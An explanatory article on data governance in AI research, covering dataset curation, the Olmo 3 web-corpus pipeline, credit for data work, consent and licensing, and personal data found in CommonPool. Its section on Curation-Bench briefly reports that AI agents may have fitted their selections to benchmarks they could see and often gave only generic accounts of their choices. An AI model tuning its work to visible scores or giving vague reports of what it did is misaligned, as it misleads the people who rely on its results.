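# Data governance in AI research: who curates datasets, who answers for their ethics, and how they are documented

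## What data governance means in AI research

Data governance in AI research is the set of rules, roles and decisions that determine who may collect, use, change, share and delete the data researchers use to train and test AI models, and who answers for that data. Much of it is about people or comes from them, including photographs, voice recordings, film ratings and forum posts. Often a handful of researchers assemble a dataset and thousands of others then download it. Governance therefore covers how creators choose and document the data, what permission they need, which committees review the work, who maintains the dataset, and what happens when someone finds it harmful.

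### Datasets and benchmarks

A dataset is a collection of items, such as texts, images or recordings, that someone has assembled to train or test AI models. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) defines it as data organised for a defined task. *fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes a much-used example called Adult, drawn from the 1994 US census database. It has nearly 50,000 rows, each describing one person by 14 attributes, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than 50,000 dollars.

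A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following hand-written rules. A benchmark is a dataset with a task and a score, which researchers use to compare models. Moritz Hardt describes the method in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: the data is split into a training set and a test set, people use the training set however they like, and their models are ranked on the test set. MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and the score is the share of test digits that a model misreads. In a ranking from February 1999, that share ranged from 12 per cent for the simplest method to 0.7 per cent for the best.

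Barocas and colleagues write that benchmark creators mostly do not intend their datasets as training data for real applications, but that others often use them that way. Language models have further blurred the distinction between training and test data. Companies train them on large parts of the web, and Hardt points out that an evaluator then cannot know what a model was trained on, which may include material very similar to the test. The distinction still matters for governance because a wrong label in training data can affect every model trained on it, while a wrong label in a test set distorts the ranking of models that were never trained on it.

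### Why researchers release data to strangers

The habit of sharing datasets goes back to a disagreement over results. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace the first machine-learning benchmark to Bell Labs in the late 1950s, where Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky scanned 1,800 letters and digits by 50 writers and stored them on punch cards. The two men reported that they could not reproduce Woody Bledsoe's results. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman posted him the cards. Bledsoe trained his method on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other ten and got an error rate of about 60 per cent. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation then used the same characters and the same split and got 41.7 per cent. Because both men had used the same data, anyone could see that Chow's method was better.

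A much later experiment showed why a description of the data would not have been enough. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran many existing models on them. Barocas and colleagues report that every model did worse on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress, although models that did well on the old test set also did well on the new one. If laboratories each collected their own data by following a published procedure, their scores could not be compared, so they share one copy. Benchmarks have since grown from an aid to funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

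Sharing datasets also saves labour. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), put a collection of datasets online because he needed them himself and thought it ridiculous that the field had no such service. The UCI repository now holds more than 500 datasets. The most popular contains measurements of 150 iris flowers, which the botanist Edgar Anderson gathered and the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Tens of thousands of researchers have used it, mostly for purposes other than studying irises.

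*The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) describes more recent motives, based on interviews with 18 creators of widely used datasets, most of them at universities and non-profit organisations. Several wanted to give students, start-ups and poorer laboratories the kind of data that large corporations already had. The corporations were eager to use the datasets too. Julian McAuley, who released a dataset of Amazon product reviews, hears from people at Amazon and thinks they use his copy while they wait for official permission to use the company's own data. It is unclear how common this is, because companies leave little trace of their use outside published citations.

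### Governance, management and the governance of models

The term data governance comes from organisations that hold records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) cites the Data Management Association, a professional body, which defines it as the exercise of authority and control over the management of data assets. The paper also cites a 2019 review by Abraham and colleagues that emphasises decision rights and accountability. In a company, the accountable party is a board, a council or a chief data officer. A research dataset may have no such party. One creator of C4, a large collection of web text made for a Google language model, told Orr and Crawford that the team had nine members and "none of us was the dataset person".

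Data management is the daily work of storing files, backing them up, numbering versions and keeping everything readable. Data governance includes deciding which requests to remove an item, such as a photograph, are legitimate and who may grant them. Finding and deleting the item is then a management task. A laboratory can manage its files well and still have no one with the authority to decide whether to remove a photograph.

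Curation overlaps with governance more closely. It means choosing, filtering, labelling and organising what a dataset contains, and keeping it usable. Jernite and colleagues treat this work as separate from governance, which for them concerns access, control and the dealings between the people involved. Under this distinction, picking the photographs is curation, while deciding who may pick them and who answers for the choice is a matter of governance. The distinction is useful as long as it does not hide the decisions curators make.

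AI model governance covers which models people may build, what tests those models must pass, and who may release or use them. Rules about a dataset only partly govern the models trained on it. Deleting a record from the dataset does not change a model that has already been trained. *Data Governance for the Machine Learning Pipeline*, a chapter in The Turing Way, an online handbook for researchers, explains that removing personal information from a trained model is still an open technical problem.

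Zable and Verhulst (2026), in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, argue that data governance is becoming inseparable from AI governance. In their example from Taiwan, a navigation app displayed accurate countdowns for red lights, although the official timing data was on protected government networks and had never been public. The company had worked out the timings from vehicles' stopping patterns and GPS traces, so restricting access to the official dataset did not keep them private. The argument rests on two workshops with nineteen practitioners, whom Zable and Verhulst do not present as a representative sample. Dataset rules could also still have applied in the Taiwan case, because someone collected the GPS traces and could have set terms covering this use.

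### The stages of a dataset's life

Writers divide the life of a dataset into different stages. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, borrow five from software engineering (requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance) and stress that they form a cycle, since a problem found late sends people back to the beginning. Eight stages suit governance questions better: purpose, collection, filtering, labelling, release, reuse, correction and withdrawal. Khan and Hanna (2022), in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, match each stage of development with the people it may harm, who differ considerably from stage to stage.

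Data governance starts with the dataset creator, the person or team that assembles and releases the dataset. The creator decides its purpose, sometimes together with a funder. The speech dataset TIMIT, whose first prototype appeared in 1988, exists because Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, wanted to measure whether the speech research he funded was making progress. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend that creators write down who needs the data and for what uses before they collect any, and note a natural inclination to start collecting right away.

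Data collection involves data subjects, the people the data is about, whether or not they know of the dataset. They may not be the people who made the items. For example, a person in a photograph may not have taken it. TIMIT's 630 speakers, mostly Texas Instruments employees, each spoke ten sentences for the recording. The creators of ImageNet, a large database of labelled images, collected candidate images from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, a method that requires no contact with anyone in the pictures.

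Creators next filter the data, removing duplicates, poor copies, offensive material or whatever falls outside the dataset's purpose. The 2012 ImageNet competition used only 1,000 categories from a database that had reached about 32,000. The 1,000 included 118 breeds of dog and three kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), and the reasons for the exact choice are not entirely clear. The competition's subset is a derivative dataset, which is one made by filtering, relabelling or combining earlier datasets. It became so popular that most researchers who say "ImageNet" mean the subset.

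Annotators attach labels to items or check existing labels, and are often paid by the task. For ImageNet, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries decided whether each candidate image belonged to its category. They found the work through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs.

When creators release a dataset, they place it with a host, such as Hugging Face or their own website, from which others download it. They usually also publish a paper about the dataset at a conference, whose reviewers read the paper. Neither step guarantees that anyone checks the data itself. Jernite and colleagues observe that people who submit data to public repositories must decide for themselves whether they have legal grounds to share it, and often lack the expertise to make that decision.

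Users handle the reuse of a dataset. A user is anyone who trains a model on the dataset, tests a model with it or builds another dataset from it. Some users have aims the creator never considered. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by nearly 500,000 subscribers for a competition to predict further ratings. It replaced user names with code numbers. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov re-identified some of the subscribers by matching their ratings with public ones on the film site IMDb. Class action lawsuits and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission followed, and Netflix cancelled a second competition.

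Correcting a dataset requires someone who receives error reports and has time to act on them. Hutchinson and colleagues call this person the maintainer, though the usual term is data steward when the duty extends to decisions about use. They add that money for creating infrastructure is often easier to find than money for maintaining it. Even a prompt correction changes only the host's copy, not the copies users have already downloaded.

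A dataset's last stage may be deprecation, in which its creator or host gives public notice that nobody should use it any longer. They may or may not remove the files. Ananny, Corry and colleagues found in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* that the field had largely overlooked this stage and had no standard way of handling it. They also identified several deprecated datasets that stayed in circulation.

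For decades few creators left a full account of these steps. TIMIT was an exception, with thorough documentation that gave the speakers' dialect region, sex and race. MNIST was more typical. Its creators reshuffled and rescaled images from an older government collection, but the exact procedure was lost, and researchers had to reconstruct it some twenty years later by matching images from the two collections. On 23 March 2018 Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues posted a first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposed that creators answer a set list of questions about every dataset. Other proposals quickly followed. Hutchinson and colleagues wanted a separate document for each stage of development. They described a field that still had no version control or permanent identifiers for datasets and gave little credit for careful data work. By 2022 Jernite and colleagues had gone beyond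 documents and designed an international organisation to govern language data.

### An invented example: the portrait dataset

Later sections return to this invented case. A doctoral student wants to study how well computers read faces. The student writes a script that collects 200,000 portrait photographs from a photo-sharing site, where some photographers have attached licences that allow copying. Nobody contacts the people in the pictures. The student pays crowdworkers a few cents per image to label each face with an apparent age and an expression. A conference accepts the paper, and the student puts the dataset on a public platform, graduates and takes a job elsewhere. Two years later, a company that has had no contact with the student trains a commercial product on the photographs.

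One person has here been creator, curator and maintainer. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) notes that in smaller projects a few people can cover several roles, and when this student leaves, all of them fall vacant together. The case raises these questions:

- Who decided which faces went in, which stayed out and what the labels would be, and did anyone check those choices?
- Did the student need permission from the photographers, from the people pictured, or from both, and does a licence to copy a photograph say anything about the person in it?
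- Should a university committee have examined the project before collection began, and what should the conference have looked at before it accepted the paper?
- If the product harms someone, who answers for the dataset's part in it: the student, the supervisor, the university, the platform or the company?
- Who looks after the photographs now that the student has left?
- When a woman finds her portrait in the dataset and wants it out, whom does she write to, and what happens to the copies and to the company's model?
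- What should the student have written down about the dataset, and would the company have read it?
- Does the company have to tell anyone what it trained the product on?

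## Curation: who chooses what goes into a dataset

The student in the portrait example curated the dataset alone, and nobody else had to approve the choice of website, pictures or labels. Large web datasets involve more people and a lot of software, but they also depend on choices that a few people made, often for cost or convenience.

### Curation in archives and in machine learning

Archivists and librarians mean something broader by curation than most machine-learning researchers do. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) quote an archival definition of curation as "maintaining and adding value to digital research data for current and future use". Such a curator follows a written policy to decide which data to keep and which to discard, and schedules reviews of what was kept. One aim is to keep the collection small enough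 to store and search. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, tend to present the size of a dataset as an achievement, and Bhardwaj and colleagues note that many of them use "data curation" loosely to mean data collection. Among developers of language models, the term now usually means removing and reweighting text until models trained on the rest score better on benchmarks.

*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) places ways of collecting on a scale from "laissez-faire" to "interventionist". At the laissez-faire end, researchers take in bulk whatever a website offers. At the interventionist end, an archive begins with a mission statement naming the subjects or groups whose records it will collect. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe, for example, exists to document women's lives. Dataset creators more often start from what is already online. Going by titles alone, Jo and Gebru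 counted at least seven papers about Twitter at one language-processing conference in 2019, five more about social media text and nine about online news.

Archives also divide each decision among several people. Jo and Gebru interviewed staff of the Hoover Archives at Stanford, where committees set the mission and a more specific policy on what to collect and where to look. Professional curators then appraise each collection for its fit with the mission, its rarity, the authenticity of its origin and its value to future generations. Finally, staff go through the folders and may discard papers that are irrelevant or too private. Archivists record these decisions. Jo and Gebru call such layers of review unheard of in machine learning.

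Jo and Gebru tried their ideas on WebText, the dataset OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2. OpenAI had gathered about 8 million documents by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. It blocked forums with sexually explicit or offensive content and removed Wikipedia, but otherwise Reddit's users chose what went in. A 2013 survey had found that American Reddit users were more likely than other people to be young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement that would have made WebText's scope clear, and another for a companion dataset of American English from people who seldom write online, to which community archives and oral histories could contribute.

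Jo and Gebru accept that curating datasets as archives do would be expensive, because it requires full-time staff and careful records, and datasets are usually much larger than archives. Selective collecting also gives archivists power over what survives, and until the 1960s traditional archives mostly kept the papers of governments and social elites. Jo and Gebru reply that having several people work under a written policy still spreads that power more widely than having one engineer compile a dataset. That seems right, but they describe procedures and do not test whether datasets collected this way lead to better or fairer models.

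### How one web corpus was made

No committee can read billions of web pages, so developers write rules and train small models to sort them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, did this to build Dolma 3 Mix, the main training text for its Olmo 3 family of language models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the process step by step.

Ai2 took most of the text from 104 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages and, as *CORTEX* (2026) notes, lets anyone use the archive for free, even commercially. The snapshots ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. Their contents depended on the route of Common Crawl's crawler, the program that follows links and copies pages, and later filtering could not add pages that the crawler never reached. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points to research on how such routes can favour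 older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions.

The team then dropped pages from spam and adult sites on a blocklist. Next it removed documents that were very short or very long, had too many symbols or too few letters, were highly repetitive, or contained common spam phrases. A classifier, a model that sorts items into classes, identified the language of each document, and the team kept only those in English. After some further rules about sentences, 38.8 billion documents remained, a cut of 84.6 per cent. Keeping only English was a decision about whom the model would serve, which the team could not have settled by measurement.

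After choosing a language, a team must decide how sure a classifier has to be that a document is in that language. For its Hindi corpus, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) kept documents that scored at least 0.69 out of 1 on the first check. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) set the threshold at 0.87 for the second check of its Portuguese corpus. The scores come from different classifiers, so the Portuguese threshold is not necessarily stricter. In both cases, a higher threshold gives purer text but loses more pages that mix languages or use unusual spelling.

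Ai2's team next removed duplicates in three passes, each of which required it to define what counts as the same text. It first removed exact copies, which made up 67 per cent of the documents. It then grouped near-copies, such as one article under different page headers, and kept the most recently crawled version from each group. Finally, it cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, many of them menus and footers, while leaving at least one instance of each. This left 9.7 billion documents. The team knew that deduplication erases the number of copies, which is a weak sign of quality, but accepted the loss because it planned to repeat good text later, using its own measure of quality.

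That measure came from another classifier, trained on examples of good and poor text. As good examples, the team chose three collections, mostly of instructions to chatbots and conversations with them, plus ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The poor examples were a sample of ordinary web text. "Quality" here means resembling a helpful answer, so a fine poem or a carefully argued court judgment might score badly. Other quality filters have had worse side effects. A dataset curator told Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, that such filters remove African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it is not "perfect English".

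In the last step, mixing, the team decided how much of each source and topic to use. It had sorted the web pages into 24 topics, with 20 quality bands in each. It trained many very small models, each on a different random mix, and tested them all on the same tasks. For each task, it used the results to fit a formula that predicted how well any mix would do, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average. For web pages, the chosen mix gave far more weight to science, mathematics, technology and software than those subjects have on the web. When the team tried this mix on a larger model, the average score improved, although scores on 13 of 54 tasks got worse.

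The choice of tests matters a great deal here. When the team swapped in tests that emphasised question answering, mathematics or programming, the same method produced mixes that favoured those skills. Some proportions were simply fixed by hand: while optimising the mix of programming languages, the team held web text at 75 per cent and code at 25. Within each web topic it also repeated high-scoring text, up to seven times. The result, according to the figures in *Olmo 3*, was as follows (a token is a word or part of a word):

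| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with formulas | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
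| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

Because of repetition, the mix contains about three times as much code as was available, and about four and a half times as much material from mathematical pages. It contains 3.15 billion unique web documents, roughly one for every eighty in the original snapshots, though many of those left out were copies.

Ai2 collected 238 million academic PDFs with its own crawler, which obeyed websites' opt-out files and did not bypass paywalls. Many contained personal information, but a rule against names and employers would have removed every research paper that lists its authors. The team instead considered whether each document was of a type meant for the public, so it could keep a conference paper and remove a bank statement even if both gave a person's name and workplace. Human annotators helped define the categories, and language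 models then applied them to the whole collection, removing 4.9 per cent of the documents that had reached this stage.

Many teams skip most of this work and inherit other people's choices. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small model, combined existing datasets of web text and code, relied on the filters that earlier teams had applied, and did not remove pages that appeared in more than one source. It weighted each source by its size on disk. This approach saves effort and makes the process easy to check, but the model also takes on someone else's idea of "educational" text, which was built into one of the datasets and which the model's developers did not re-examine.

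### Who does the choosing

Large AI companies make many of these decisions without disclosing how. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, and Orr points out that outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Outsiders also do not know how the companies judge whether licensed or user-generated data is suitable. Other curators are individuals, like the doctoral student who started the UCI repository. One curator told Zhao and colleagues about two years of downloading files by hand, "clicking and clicking", because the website did not allow automatic collection.

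Annotators have less say over a dataset than one might expect from their numbers. Jo and Gebru observe that most crowdsourcing projects give workers a fixed set of labels, so the creator's categories limit every answer. Those categories can quickly become outdated. The US census offered three racial labels in 1860 (White, Black and Mulatto) and eight in 1890. When annotators disagree, creators often go with the majority, which one curator in Zhao and colleagues' study said can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective questions. Creators who want to keep the disagreement may have trouble with reviewers, who tend to see low agreement as a sign of poor data.

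Curation also depends on which annotators a creator can find. Zhao and colleagues heard that local people label photographs of buildings much better than outsiders do, and that even 75 to 100 dollars an hour did not attract enough medical experts to label X-rays and other scans. Many creators hire annotators through a vendor, which may refuse to reveal who the workers are, where they live or what they earn. The creator then cannot tell whether, for instance, everyone who labelled expressions in the portrait dataset came from one country.

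Anyone can publish a dataset, but researchers mostly use a few. Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that the field relied heavily on datasets from a small number of elite institutions. They also found, as Bhardwaj and colleagues report, that researchers working on one task often borrow benchmarks made for another. A few years later, a curator in Zhao and colleagues' study said that most public datasets go unused, and that those that are used come from a "very, very small elite cadre" of universities with close ties to industry.

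The supply of datasets has grown greatly since then. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets, hosted 570,802 datasets on 1 December 2025, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (July 2026) puts the number above 800,000. These figures do not measure use, as Koch and colleagues did, so they do not show whether it has become less concentrated. A repository may be a slightly altered copy of another dataset or may never attract a user.

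### Why careful data work earns little credit

Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators about their work, from the first idea for a dataset through collection, labelling and cleaning to its use after release. The creators repeatedly described four difficulties: they had to weigh the benefits of a larger dataset against its drawbacks, they lacked resources, they took shortcuts in compiling data and checking its quality, and they were ambivalent about who was accountable for the result. In *Building Better Datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford turned the creators' practical advice into seven recommendations, which include ways to improve quality and diversity, and telling users clearly what a dataset is for and where it falls short.

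Between November 2023 and March 2024, Zhao and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had each curated at least one dataset with fairness in mind. These curators knew what they wanted to do but often could not do it. One wanted images from the Middle East and Africa but found mostly pictures from India, Japan and the United States. Another wanted to include languages besides Spanish and Arabic but had no data for them. Some used binary gender categories against their own convictions because medical data already came in that form. Funding was a problem at every stage, especially for maintenance. The sample leans towards North America and Europe, and because it consists of people who care about fairness, it probably makes the field look more careful than it is.

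Harm from neglected data work can take a long time to appear. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States, working in areas such as health, lending and wildlife protection. They introduced the term "data cascade" for a series of events in which an early data problem leads to larger ones later. In the portrait example, crowdworkers might consistently underestimate the ages of people from one ethnic group. The student's benchmark would not reveal the mistake, because its test labels contain it too. It would surface only when a customer of the company noticed the product failing, long after anyone could ask the crowdworkers what they had seen.

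Of the 53 practitioners, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 per cent two or more in a single project. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues' summary, the causes included the low value placed on data work, poor preparation for handling data in high-stakes fields, reuse of data outside its original context, and scarcity of data. The percentages come from interviews with people in demanding fields, so they don't measure how common cascades are in AI projects in general.

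Practitioners in all these studies broadly agree that the neglect arises because careers depend on models. Zhao and colleagues heard data described as "a second-class citizen in ML research". Few conferences and journals prioritize papers about datasets, although some major conferences, including NeurIPS, have opened a separate track for them. Careful curation is slow and costly, and it may not raise any benchmark score, whereas a better model does so immediately. Curators who do the work anyway tend to act from personal conviction, and Zhao and colleagues found that they carry most of the burden.

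Researchers' publications are consistent with what they say in interviews. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) analysed 114 publications that introduced computer-vision datasets, drawn from a collection of about 500 datasets. The datasets' creators tended to value efficiency over care and universal coverage over context. They presented their data as impartial and seldom discussed how their own position might have shaped it. Because papers leave out much of what happens in a laboratory, the analysis is better evidence of what the field rewards than of how individual creators behave.

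### A test of 25 datasets

Jo and Gebru argued that machine learning researchers could learn from archives, but did not check how far existing datasets already met archival standards. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this for 25 datasets from NeurIPS. They used the literature on data curation, libraries and archives to create a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. Evaluators used the rubric to assess what the creators had written about each dataset's contents and about their decisions in making it.

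Bhardwaj and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers struggle to apply standard curation principles, partly because of the rubric itself. Some terms have different meanings in machine learning and curation, so two people could read the same criterion and look for different evidence. Criteria loose enough to fit many kinds of dataset left much to interpretation. Using the rubric well required some knowledge of curation, and it was hard to limit how much. They also found it difficult to decide how much documentation a dataset's creators should be responsible for.

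The test covers only documents, so it supports a narrower conclusion than "machine-learning datasets are badly curated". A creator who chose carefully but wrote little would do poorly. Orr describes the opposite problem, that documentation tends to turn an improvised process into a neat sequence of steps afterwards, so a creator who writes well might do better than the work deserves. Still, a stranger who downloads the dataset can examine only the written reasons.

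### Curation by language models and agents

Language models already do some of the sorting. Ai2 used Google's Gemma 3 models to find private information in its PDFs, and the creators of the Hindi corpus had a language model grade documents for educational value and toxicity. In both projects, people decided what the models should look for. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can make that decision too. These agents are language models that can run commands, write programs and act on the results.

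Curation-Bench tests how well agents select training data by holding everything else constant. In the main task, an agent must choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 that combine images and text. The examples are used to train a model that answers questions about pictures. The agent writes a program to make the selection. Software then checks the selection for overlap with the test questions, trains the model in a fixed way, measures it on eight benchmarks and returns the scores. The agent can then revise its selection. Each agent had three sessions of ten attempts, and its result for each session was its best score.

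The model averaged 28.8 points without the extra training and reached 37.1 with the whole pool. Random selections of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9, and two selection methods designed by researchers scored 33.2 and 33.3. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, averaged 33.7 with no guidance beyond the task, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 33.3. Two agents based on the Chinese models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 33.2 and 32.8. The best agent achieved 59 per cent of the whole pool's improvement with about 1.5 per cent of the data.

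Kang and colleagues were less impressed by how the agents searched. They had a language model classify each attempt. Claude Code moved to a new type of selection method in only 27 per cent of its attempts, and 47 per cent were shallow adjustments, such as taking more examples from a source because that had helped before. Requiring it to adapt a published method at every attempt raised its best score to 34.9 points, while the better of the two researcher-designed methods needed 100,000 examples to reach 34.5. Giving it a list of strategies or summaries of research papers did not raise its best score. For its best selection, the agent picked examples on which the model made large errors, then excluded those with the largest errors as probably faulty.

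The effect of such instructions is uncertain because there were so few sessions. Results under the successful instructions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9, and other instructions, which required the agent to justify every change with evidence, lowered the average to 32.9. The agents also saw their scores on the eight benchmarks after each attempt, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the selection to those benchmarks. Most experiments concern images with text, and Kang and colleagues caution that the findings may not hold for other kinds of training data.

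The more serious limit for governance is that Curation-Bench's score does not reward an agent for leaving out a private photograph or keeping examples of a rare dialect. Kang and colleagues warn that agents may amplify biases, remove examples of under-represented groups or optimize for a narrow set of tests. They recommend that people or separate software review any dataset an agent selects before it is used. They also recommend that developers report how much guidance the agent had and how it searched, keep checking for overlap with test questions, and evaluate the resulting model on tests the agent has not seen.

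Curation-Bench makes such a review easier by storing the selection program, the list of chosen examples and the agent's notes for every attempt. Few human teams keep such complete records. The notes also need checking, because Kang and colleagues found that agents working without special instructions often gave only generic reasons for what they had done, such as "increase diversity".

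## Permission: consent, opt-outs and licences

Curators mostly collect material that other people made, and often still other people appear in it. Researchers commonly justify collecting it in one of four ways: the data was publicly visible, the people in it consented, the rights holder licensed it, or the website's operator did not forbid copying. These facts depend on different people's decisions, so establishing one does not establish the others.

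### Four claims about permission

Data is publicly visible when anyone can open it without a password or payment, regardless of who put it there. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, distinguish four parties connected to a photograph on the web: the person it shows, the copyright owner (usually the photographer), the person who uploaded it, and the site's operator. Someone who posts a self-portrait on their own website is all four, but for other photographs each may be a different party.

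Consent is a person's informed agreement to a particular use of data about them. A woman who let a friend take her picture at a wedding agreed to the picture, and perhaps to the friend putting it online, but not to crowdworkers labelling her face with an apparent age.

A licence is a rights holder's permission to copy, change or share a work under stated conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, provided the user passes on the licence text and copyright notice. Share-alike licences require anyone who adapts the work to release the result on the same terms. Non-commercial licences forbid business use, and some newer licences for AI models forbid uses such as surveillance. If a work carries no licence, its rights holder keeps full copyright, as Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Label*.

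Only rights holders can license their work, but a dataset can carry a licence label they never agreed to. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated labelled as MIT-licensed without the rights holders' permission. Copyright law sometimes allows use without a licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court held that training a model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for 1.5 billion dollars, and the settlement was approved in July 2026.

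Even a valid licence covers only the rights of whoever granted it. A photographer who licenses a wedding picture, for example, cannot consent on behalf of the woman in it. Garasto gives the same warning about permissive licences and terms of service in *Creating and Evaluating datasets in AI*, a guide for researchers.

An opt-out lets a use go ahead unless someone objects, whereas an opt-in requires agreement first. The usual opt-out on the web is robots.txt, a file where a site's operator lists crawlers that should stay away and pages that crawlers should not copy. Many sites also forbid automated copying in their terms of service. If a site has neither, a researcher knows only that the operator has not objected. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied thousands of robots.txt files for *Consent in Crisis* and explicitly declined to treat a missing one as consent. The operator may also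 be neither the author of a page nor the person it describes.

When Jernite and colleagues designed their organisation for language data, they listed control over whether data goes into a public resource, privacy, and licensing with attribution as three separate values. Control over inclusion belongs to communities as well as individuals, a claim discussed in the section on data stewards.

### "It is public, so researchers may use it"

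People who scrape the web often defend the practice by saying that the data was already public. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. Anyone could already open the page.
2. Whoever puts something on an open page accepts that strangers will see it and use it.
3. Copying the page into a dataset exposes nobody further, because the data was visible before.
4. Researchers therefore need no further permission.

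Crawlers sometimes collect material that was never meant to be public, such as a leaked database on a forum. It can also be hard to find out later whether a page was open when it was crawled. One site that supplied 0.4 per cent of the image dataset CommonPool now shows visitors a login screen, and Hong and colleagues could not tell whether it was there at the time of the crawl.

A public post does not show that the person it describes accepts its reuse if someone else uploaded it, and it is doubtful evidence even if they uploaded it themselves. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting in which it was shared. A doctor may pass a patient's information to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. On this view, posting something for one audience does not release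 it for every purpose. Hong and colleagues describe a case, with details altered to protect people, in which a high-school student gave an interview to a news site and sent in a photograph for the article. Years later, the photograph was in a dataset for training image models, with a caption that named the student at a queer event.

Legal scholars argue that copying public pages into a dataset can expose people further because it weakens their "practical obscurity", the protection they get from the effort of finding scattered facts about them. An old résumé on a forgotten page is public, but hardly anyone will come across it. A dataset gathers such pages in one place and makes them searchable.

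Researchers have extracted personal information from ChatGPT and near-identical copies of training pictures from image generators, and anyone who downloads the dataset can read it directly. A defender of scraping can argue that a model learns patterns from billions of items and that nobody reads any one of them, which is true of most items but not all.

The more practical defence is that nobody could ask everyone for permission. If the student in the portrait example spent five minutes finding and writing to the person in each of the 200,000 pictures, the task would take about nine years of full-time work. For web datasets with billions of items, it would be impossible. Critics of scraping largely agree. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that people already face too many notices, and too many hidden inferences about them, to make informed choices. Solove and others conclude that the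 law should stop relying on individual consent alone and put duties on those who collect the data.

However, the difficulty of asking people for consent does not give researchers permission to use their data. A hospital could not publish its former patients' records just because it had lost touch with them. The defence works only if the research is worth doing at this size and could not be done with fewer people, or with people who had agreed. That is plausible for a general language model, but much less so for a doctoral study of how well computers read faces, for which a few thousand volunteers might have been enough.

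Privacy laws also differ in how far they protect information that is already public. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about an identifiable person wherever it came from, so a face on an open web page counts as personal data. Anyone who processes it needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest weighed against the person's rights, although the regulation relaxes some duties for research with safeguards. California's privacy act exempts much of what people have made public themselves or widely distributed media have published. Hong and colleagues doubt that this exemption would cover a whole scraped dataset, because it depends on who published each item and how. The act also covers only businesses above certain thresholds, which probably excludes a university team.

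### Personal data in CommonPool

In April 2023, the curators of DataComp CommonPool released a dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs drawn from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They published it as a table of web addresses and captions, with a program that downloads each image from its original site. They warned in the documentation that the dataset was highly likely to contain sensitive data. They also ran software to detect faces, and the download program blurs those faces unless the user turns this off.

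In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the dataset, 12.8 million pairs. They used software to read text inside the pictures and to flag names, numbers and other personal details in that text and the captions. The software raised many false alarms, so they checked the flagged items themselves. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates. They also found a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and condition.

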